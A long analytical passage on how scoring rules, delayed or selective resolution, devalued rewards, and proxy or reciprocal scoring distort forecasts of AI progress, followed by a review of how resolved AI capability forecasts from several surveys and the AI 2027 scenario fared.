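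Organisers could tell forecasters only that honesty gives them the best chance, and withhold the payoff figures. Danz and colleagues find this jarring, since the incentives are supposed to encourage honesty. The secrecy would also be hard to maintain on a public forecasting site that explains its formula and posts a score after every resolution. Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions instead, such as whether a probability is above or below 30%, where organisers can penalise a wrong answer noticeably more.

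Outside stakes are a problem for lottery payment even in theory because, as Armantier and Treich point out, all of a forecaster's payments, including the stakes, would have to be in lottery tickets. A shareholder who would be rich in a fast world, for example, may value the prize less there. This is part of the wider problem that rewards can be worth less in some futures.

### Paying a flat fee

A flat fee doesn't depend on the forecast, so it gives forecasters no financial reason to distort their reports. In one version of the Burkina Faso experiment, subjects saw the high payments but knew that they would receive 3,000 francs whatever they chose. On average, their reports were closer to the true probabilities than under real payment by score, but they were also noisier. Subjects more often ranked two events in the wrong order or put a probability on the wrong side of one half. Armantier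 and Treich conclude that a flat fee may be better for someone willing to accept more noise in return for less bias.

Those subjects could calculate every probability from the rules of the dice, whereas forecasters of AI milestones have to do research. If a day's reading improves their expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09, it raises their expected payment by 16% of the full sum if they are paid by score, but not at all if they are paid a flat fee. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) chooses among proper rules by maximising this reward for effort. By comparison, reporting 0.86 instead of 0.9 on 50 correlated questions worsens the expected score by less than 0.002. An organiser who switches to a flat fee to avoid that distortion could easily lose far more accuracy if forecasters stop reading.

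## What if outcomes arrive late, selectively, or in worlds where the reward is worth less?

Paying forecasters by score encourages them to do research only if they expect to collect the payment, and an AI question may take five years to resolve. A yes may also come years before a no could, and the money may be worth less in a world that advanced AI has transformed. Either of these can make one answer matter more to the forecaster than the other, so the report that serves them best differs from their belief, even if the scoring rule is strictly proper and they don't mind risk.

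### Weighting the two answers

Suppose a forecaster believes that a yes has probability p, and their score counts with weight w₁ after a yes and w₀ after a no. The weight can be the chance that anyone counts the score, the value of the reward in that world, or the product of the two. If S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) are the scores that a report of r earns after a yes and a no, the forecaster wants the best value of

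p·w₁·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·w₀·S(r, 0)

Dividing this by p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀ doesn't change which report is best, because the divisor doesn't depend on r. After the division, the weights on the two scores add up to 1, so the result is the expected score of someone who believes

p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

This is therefore the unique best report under any strictly proper rule. The same formula gave the best reports in the contests with lottery prizes, where the weights came from competition between entrants. The forecaster gets the odds to report by multiplying the odds they believe by w₁/w₀.

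| Belief | w₁/w₀ = 0.1 | w₁/w₀ = 0.5 | w₁/w₀ = 1 | w₁/w₀ = 2 | w₁/w₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Adding questions doesn't reduce the distortion, because the formula applies to each question separately.

### When a yes can arrive before a no

The question "Will any AI system reach milestone X by the end of 2030?" resolves yes as soon as a system reaches the milestone, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. Suppose organisers ask a hundred such questions in early 2026. Each has a 30% chance of a yes, and 40% of the yeses arrive by the end of 2027. If the organisers score only the questions that have resolved by then, they will score about 12, all of them yeses. A forecaster who honestly reported 0.3 on every question will have an average Brier score of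 0.49, and one who reported 0.9 will have 0.01. After all the questions have resolved, their averages will be about 0.21 and 0.57.

A forecaster who cares only about the 2027 review should report 1, because w₀ is zero. A later review gives a no some weight if the forecaster expects it to happen. Suppose they see a 20% chance that the organisers will still be keeping score after the 2030 deadline. Then w₀ is 0.2. A yes counts if it arrives before the first review or if the organisers last until the second, so w₁ is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The best report is

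0.3 × 0.52 / (0.3 × 0.52 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.53

Delay has a similar effect even if every score eventually counts. Suppose a forecaster will be paid in 2027 if the answer is yes and in 2030 if it is no. If they discount future money at 10% a year, they value a payment in 2030 at 75% of the same payment in 2027. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 0.30 then does best by reporting 0.36.

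A shared driver also affects how many questions have resolved by the time of a review. The 2027 review might have fifty resolved questions after two years of fast progress, but only five after two slow years. Data pooled from several such reviews will therefore come mostly from fast periods.

Sempere and Lawsen found a version of this problem in the rule that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open used in 2021. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open. If a question planned for a year resolved after two weeks, those two weeks counted as much as a full year on another question. In their example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves no after a year. For a forecast during the first two weeks, w₁ is 1 and w₀ is 2/52, so the best report is 74%.

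They also quote a forecaster in the top 1% on another platform, CSET-Foretell, who had noticed this sort of incentive. The question was whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. He expected to earn a lot of points if it did, but the question would take years to resolve as a no, and he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

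Forecasters don't need to be this calculating for the rule to do harm. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who happen to overstate such probabilities will rise in the rankings, and others may treat their scores as feedback and learn to do the same. On a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, the early forecasts were too high, as the incentive would predict. (A single question is weak evidence, since the crowd may simply have been wrong.)

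The flaw could also have affected research. The Good Judgment Project improved its scores by moving the crowd's average forecast closer to 0 or 1, and Sempere and Lawsen show that the flawed rule sometimes rewards this even when the original forecast is correct. They guess that the effect on the project's findings was small. The company that grew out of the project told them it had pointed out the problem during the original tournament, but that other participants had voted against fixing it.

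### Fixed dates and short deadlines

As a remedy, Sempere and Lawsen propose weighting each question by the share of its planned duration for which it stayed open. In their example, the first two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 whichever way the question resolves, and 10% is again the best report. Forecasters earn fewer points on a question that resolves early, which can seem unfair. Metaculus already scored this way in 2021, and this surprised enough new users that the site added an explanation to its help page.

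In the 2027 review, organisers can count only the questions whose deadlines have passed, whether or not others have resolved early. They would then score the question about milestone X after 2030, even if a system reached the milestone in 2026. To get an earlier result, they can ask a separate question with a deadline at the end of 2027. The honest forecaster, who gives the milestone a 30% chance and places 40% of that chance before the new deadline, would report 0.12, and organisers could score the question in the review whichever way it resolved.

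*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would give faster feedback, but skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term questions. Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that short-term forecasters may learn to expect little change, which could make their long-term forecasts worse.

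Scoring can also become selective because forecasters choose which questions to answer. Suppose someone's average Brier score is 0.16. Answering a question whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8 will worsen that average in expectation, even if they know the probability exactly. A report between 0.4 and 0.6 will worsen it however the question resolves. This gives them a reason to skip uncertain AI milestones, but no reason to misreport on the questions they answer. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring an answer to every question, or filling each gap with the community's median forecast.

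### Rewards after transformative AI

Selective scoring usually makes a yes count for more, but on some AI questions the reward itself is worth less after a yes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.3 chance of transformative AI by a certain date, and expects money to be worth half as much to them if it arrives. Then w₁ is 0.5, w₀ is 1, and the best report is

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.18

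Sempere uses the question of whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth to illustrate the problem. Forecasters have an incentive to answer no, because the reward would be worth less to them if they already had such wealth. In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody could collect a reward, so w₁ is zero and the best report is 0, however likely the forecaster thinks extinction is.

The distortion can spread to questions that have no direct effect on the value of money. In the two-world example, suppose money is worth half as much in the fast world. The forecaster believes that world has probability 0.4, but should report as if it had probability

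0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25

Their best report on each of the ten milestones is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375 instead of 0.48. A joint forecast would have the same problem, because the best one would also give the fast world a probability of 0.25.

Organisers would need to know the weights to double the payment after transformative AI by the right amount for each forecaster, or to correct the published forecasts afterwards, and the weights differ between people. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI may need the money more in that world. If it is worth twice as much to them there, they would report 0.46 when they believe 0.3. Doubling the payment also doesn't help with outcomes that nobody survives.

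As with outside stakes, a small payment gives forecasters little reason to misreport. A forecaster who can earn up to $100 under the Brier score gains only about $1.30 by reporting 0.18 instead of 0.3. Sempere notes that forecasting platforms generally pay little or nothing, so most people forecast as a hobby.

Reputation may also matter more than money. Sempere and Lawsen argue that the prestige of ranking near the top of a tournament can outweigh the prize. A forecaster can also benefit from a good reputation before transformative AI arrives, while that reputation is still valuable. But being right may bring more recognition in some worlds than in others, and recognition would be worth little after a catastrophe. If correctly predicting a transformation brought three times as much recognition as correctly predicting its absence, a forecaster who believed the transformation had a probability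 of 0.3 would report 0.56.

Selective scoring is probably the bigger practical problem because it changes the scores. People who overstate the chance of a yes would score better in the 2027 review even if nobody had thought about incentives. Devalued money leaves the scores unchanged, so it distorts forecasts only if forecasters take it into account.

### Scoring against a proxy

Organisers could avoid both problems by paying forecasters before the outcome is known. The payment would then have the same value whatever happened later, but organisers would need something other than the outcome to score against.

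Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, propose using a substitute probability, such as an average of many people's forecasts. The quadratic version of their rule gives a report r the score

1 − (r − proxy)²

This is the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better, with the proxy in place of the outcome. If the forecaster expects the proxy to average m, their expected penalty for reporting r is (r − m)² plus the proxy's variance, so the best report is m. That report is honest only if m equals the forecaster's own probability, so the rule is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average value equals the true probability.

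An unbiased proxy only has to be right on average. If the true probability is 0.3, a proxy that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 still makes 0.3 the best report. The outcome itself, coded as 1 or 0, is also an unbiased proxy, so ordinary proper scoring is a special case of scoring against a proxy.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the rule on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project. Their proxy was the average forecast, moved closer to 0 or 1. If the average is m, the proxy is

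m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

which turns 0.7 into 0.84. The adjustment is useful because forecasters often have different pieces of evidence, so their average can be more cautious than a forecast based on all the evidence together.

One study compared 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, it used the outcomes of 30 questions to decide who was better, then checked how often proxy scores and outcome-based scores on up to 30 other questions gave the same result. Proxy scores matched slightly more often with one to four questions, and outcome-based scores matched more often with five or more. With 30 questions, proxy scores matched 65% of the time and outcome-based scores 71%. After accounting for noise in the initial comparison, the study estimated that the two methods identified the truly better forecaster 73% and 82% of the time, respectively.

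Proxy scores probably did well on short lists because they vary less by chance. An outcome is either 0 or 1, and the forecaster who was closer to it scores better, while a proxy is usually somewhere in between. But the test measured only how well the scores identify good forecasters. The participants weren't trying to earn good proxy scores, so the test doesn't show whether people would report honestly if they were.

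A good proxy would be especially useful when questions share a driver. If the proxy is 0.48 in the two-world example, then whichever world occurs, the honest forecaster has no penalty, and the forecasters who report 0.2 and 0.9 have penalties of 0.078 and 0.176 per question. But if the crowd is sure that progress will be slow and the proxy is 0.2, the forecaster who reports 0.2 comes first even if the fast world occurs.

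### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If they expect the other team to research the question carefully and forecast well, their best guess about that median should be their best guess about the truth. The method can therefore reward forecasts of events many decades away, or of what would happen under a policy that no government will adopt.

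But forecasters can agree without doing research. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people forecasting how many people will die in pandemics in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could agree on 500 million after serious modelling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 0 without doing any work. In each case, nobody gains if only they change their answer. If everyone knows that one of them will always do the research, and they expect research to lead them all to the same answer, only the careful forecast is stable.

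In their first experiment, 1,284 online participants (after exclusions) forecast ten quantities two or more weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes (outcome scoring), and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). In a control group, accuracy had no effect on the prizes. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 with outcome scoring and −0.52 with reciprocal scoring, which was not a significant difference, and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used each participant's full range of estimates, outcome scoring was significantly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51).

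The experiment tested only part of the method, because the superforecasters were competing to predict the outcomes and didn't have to guess what the other participants would say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore describes the design as much closer to proxy scoring.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters did have to predict each other's forecasts. They estimated US COVID-19 deaths with no change of policy and under 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly by how many lives each would save in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median forecast for deaths that year was about 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. This shows that similar answers from two teams don't guarantee accuracy, although one miss doesn't prove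 that the forecasts were unreasonable.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%.

### An error that everyone shares

Suppose a forecaster believes each milestone has a 0.48 chance but knows that the other team will report 0.2, because its members haven't considered the possibility of fast progress. Under reciprocal scoring with a squared penalty, the forecaster would lose 0.078 per question by reporting 0.48 and nothing by reporting 0.2, so they have an incentive to withhold what they know. If fast progress then occurs, both teams will have been badly wrong but will still have received the full reward.

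This can happen even if everyone believes 0.48. If they each expect the others to report 0.2, they will all report 0.2, and their scores will show that they guessed each other's reports correctly.

Karger and colleagues argue that large teams reduce the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an important article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But people who follow the same sources won't find or miss articles independently. Even an article that is easy to find may have no effect on the forecast if most readers dismiss it.

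Forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake may resist some of this pressure. In a model that Karger and colleagues describe, such a forecaster reports a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. With equal weights, the forecaster in the example reports 0.34. The model implies honest reports only because it assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so a forecaster has no reason to expect others' estimates to be higher or lower than their own.

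That assumption may fail for AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on several benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Two groups that erred in the same direction could have earned good reciprocal scores by predicting each other's forecasts. Organisers can check for shared errors by also scoring the same people on short-term questions with real outcomes, although accuracy on next year's benchmarks doesn't guarantee accuracy about the next decade.

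### AI panels that score people against people

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about catastrophes. The clearest example of a related method among AI panels active in 2025 and 2026 is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the questions concern measurable quantities, such as AI's share of US electricity use, but in one, respondents predict what percentage of LEAP panellists will say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid.

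This differs from reciprocal scoring because the panellists will vote after seeing what happened. Today's experts will score worse if they all underestimate progress and the 2030 panel recognises this. However, forecasters are still predicting other people's opinions, and that prediction need not match their own probability of rapid progress.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, illustrates the difference with a panel of 57. A forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 49 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21 panellists, or 37%. (The post gives 35%.)

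The average expert answered 23%, which the LEAP report originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. If experts expected a tenth of the panel to misjudge the pace in either direction, that answer would imply they believed the chance was only 16%. But it is unclear how many respondents answered the literal question, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it.

The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so without a vote there would be nothing to score. Its researchers also trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one expert's. titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable, but recommends also asking experts directly how likely they think rapid progress is. Nobody could score that answer objectively, but comparing it with the expert's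 forecast of the vote would help separate their view of AI from their view of the panel.

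## What do resolved AI capability forecasts show?

Many short-term AI questions now have answers, so we can use them to judge forecasts without waiting for the vote that a panel will hold in 2030. Most of the forecasters underestimated progress, while the best-known scenario of rapid progress has somewhat overestimated it. These errors could come from lasting biases, or mostly from one uncertain quantity, the pace of AI progress, which some people guessed too low and others too high.

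### Do AI benchmarks share a driver?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number summarises AI progress well only if those scores tend to rise together, which they seem to do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at five benchmarks, which cover machine-learning research, software repairs, cybersecurity, everyday computer use and advanced mathematics. It describes their scores as quite correlated and suggests that they may all reflect the same underlying capability, but it doesn't estimate how much of the variation in scores that capability explains.

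A single model release can also affect the outcomes of several questions. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 55% to 71.7%. It didn't lead on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score at the end of 2024, 0.61. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, affected questions in two surveys. It far exceeded one panel's forecast for a programming benchmark. According to Epoch AI, it also seems to have met OpenAI's own standard for giving non-experts meaningful help with biological and similar weapons, an outcome most participants in the other survey had thought unlikely.

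The link may extend beyond benchmarks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that AI companies' annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The evidence is weaker than it looks because any two quantities that grow steadily for several years will appear closely related. The update also lists other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers.

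The same update uses three methods to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. They are based on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, was struck that all three gave basically the same answer and became somewhat more confident. But each method estimates only how capable the AI would have to be. All three dates then come from the same model of how fast capability will grow, so if that model is wrong, all three will be wrong.

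### Metaculus' early AI questions

In 2023, after a critic called its record on yes/no AI questions "near chance", Metaculus reviewed its resolved AI questions, of which 64 were yes/no and 88 asked for a number. The table shows the average scores of the site's two aggregate forecasts, where lower is better. The community prediction is a median of users' forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records, then makes the result more extreme.

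| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or a uniform distribution | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The site's own aggregate did better on the yes/no questions and slightly worse on the numerical ones. One of the review's authors explained that the community had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions it got most wrong, and that extremising increased that overconfidence.

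To see how much luck could matter, Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated community. It scored worse than the real community's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so that score was no evidence of poor calibration. The simulation assumed that the 64 questions resolved independently. We can roughly reproduce its result by supposing that every forecast was either 25% or 75%. The expected Brier score is then 0.1875, with a standard error of 0.027, and the chance of a score worse than 0.207 is 24%.

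If the scores on different questions had an average correlation of 0.1, the 64 questions would provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error would rise to 0.073. The community's lead over a constant forecast of 50% would fall from 1.6 standard errors to 0.6. The true correlation may well be lower, because the questions covered laws, funding and company strategy as well as capabilities. But Metaculus acknowledges that a basic mistake, such as one about access to hardware, can spoil forecasts on other AI questions. Metaculus doesn't say in the review whether the community expected progress to be too fast or too slow.

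### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts until the end of October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of a 2025 report, covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by then. AI systems did better than most participants expected on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). They also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

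| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer on all four questions, but we can't tell how strongly this favours them without knowing how closely each group thought the outcomes were linked. If both groups considered the outcomes independent, multiplying the probabilities gives the full set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which is 65 times higher. If both groups thought the outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the probability of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, less than four times higher. A ratio of 65 would be strong evidence that the experts understood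 AI progress better, but a ratio below four would be only modest evidence.

The Olympiad forecast is among those that have resolved partly because the result came early. Participants had forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold, so the question would still have been open if none had won by 2025.

Forecasters in the tournament expected too much progress on climate technology, so the tournament gives little support to the idea that forecasters always expect too little change. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

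Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but even it didn't clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

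AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 participants found the survey through the site's newsletter or X posts. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. In the table, revenue is the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and public concern is the share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

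| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These results are better evidence about a shared driver than correlations between benchmark scores are. Forecasters already expect scores to rise, and two benchmarks can rise together for years even if a surprise on one doesn't help predict a surprise on the other. Many forecasts would be wrong in the same direction only if the surprises occurred together.

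In 2025 the surprises were mixed. Five of the seven results were above the median forecast, but two of those were above it by very little, and if each result had an independent 50% chance of being higher, at least five would be higher 23% of the time. Cybench scores rose much more than forecasters expected, and SWE-bench scores rose less. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast in a year when the mathematics forecast was nearly exact, so commercial success probably has some drivers of its own. (The starting figure for revenue was already several months out of date, which accounts for part of that error.)

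The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of several risks from its models. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. These median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, but all three answers depended on one company and its models. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that risk from its list.

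Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, probably because benchmark progress in 2025 was close to the middle of the participants' forecasts.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

The LEAP panel has mostly predicted slower AI progress than has occurred so far. In November and December 2025, its organisers asked panellists to predict the best score any AI system would achieve by the end of 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

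The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a comment under the institute's post, the test had only 15, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. At the time of the survey, each of the top four models had solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones.

LEAP also asked about a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey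 closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the median expert's year-end forecast.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in LEAP, compared several groups' forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's. The actual score was 94% by September. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. (For LiveCodeBench Pro,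 Todd reports a score of 53% at the end of 2025 rather than the institute's 33%. Either figure is well above the panel's forecast.)

An October scorecard of end-of-year forecasts can already show underestimates but not overestimates. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for all the leading companies may prove too high, but it did not yet count as an overestimate. He notes that forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, and such successes attract less attention than broken records.

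### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI progress might lead to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%.

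The total depends on how the graders combine the metrics. Grouping the predictions into categories gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results for individual metrics also depended on what they were compared with. METR's 80% measure moved at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error.

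The scenario overestimated a benchmark score and underestimated revenue. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. Todd writes that by September 2026, the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

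A proper scoring rule can't be applied to AI 2027, because the scenario describes one path without giving its probability. The path was what its authors considered the most likely course of events, and it ran earlier than their median forecast. If they thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario, the 65% figure doesn't show that their beliefs were wrong.

In November 2026 the same group concluded that it had underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version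 of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters in the group now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

This was an estimate, not a resolved question. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If we apply the same 80% share to a speed-up of 1.3, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.2, which would have been far less surprising.

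### One wrong guess or a real bias?

Todd's explanation of his errors closely resembles the two-world example. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would continue at the faster pace or return to the earlier one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster pace continued, so his forecasts were too low on one question after another. An honest forecaster who was unsure of the pace would have had the same record.

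This account also applies to AI 2027, whose scenario was too fast. If AI 2027 assumed faster progress than the panels did, and the actual pace fell between them, then a single quantity, the pace of progress, explains both sets of errors. We would then have learnt roughly how fast progress was, but very little about whose method works better.

Feedback weakens the defence, because a coherent forecaster who sees earlier answers can't expect to keep making errors in the same direction. The institute published the results of its 2022 tournament in September 2025, two months before LEAP's question about LiveCodeBench Pro, and the median expert still expected slow progress. Many of the LEAP panellists had not taken part in the tournament, but all of them could read the published results.

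Some errors also have causes that would recur in any year. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects only another two-point gain at 10% will underestimate progress on every new benchmark with low early scores. Todd corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and reports that his later forecasts were more accurate. He forecast six hours for METR's 80% measure at the end of 2026, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

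LEAP's panellists also revised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89 on a scale with a maximum of 10, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. These revisions don't show whether the panel has now raised its expectations enough.

There are too few periods to show statistically whether forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. The 2022 tournament and LEAP's forecasts for 2026 both underestimated it, while the survey for 2025 had mixed results on benchmarks. If unbiased forecasters had an independent 50% chance of underestimating progress in each period, they would do so in five periods out of five about 3% of the time. We have only three periods, one with a mixed result, and they aren't independent, because the faster trend that began in 2024 affected all three.

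Whether forecasts overestimate or underestimate progress may also depend on what people measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that the company's AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He argues that benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier. His article uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the large acceleration, so he and METR may be describing different companies as well as different measures. If Naam is right, a forecaster could have underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress on useful work in the same year.

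### How many independent outcomes are there?

We can make a rough estimate from the 2022 tournament, the survey for 2025 and LEAP. The tournament provides the four AI outcomes above, the survey provides ten, and LEAP provides five that Todd discusses: FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's 80% measure, revenue and the share of work tasks that people do with AI. Four of the LEAP forecasts are for the end of 2026, but we can count them already because the actual values have reached or come close to what the panel forecast.

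That makes 19 outcomes. AI 2027 adds few new ones because most of its main metrics are already on the list. For instance, both AI 2027 and the survey for 2025 overestimated SWE-bench scores, but the two errors were largely the same surprise. We leave out Metaculus' early questions because the review doesn't separate questions about capabilities from those about laws and funding.

The effective number of outcomes depends on how strongly score differences are correlated within each of the three periods and between them. The table shows the results of the earlier formula under three sets of assumptions, with all 19 score differences assumed to be equally variable.

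| Correlation within a period | Correlation between periods | Effective number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |

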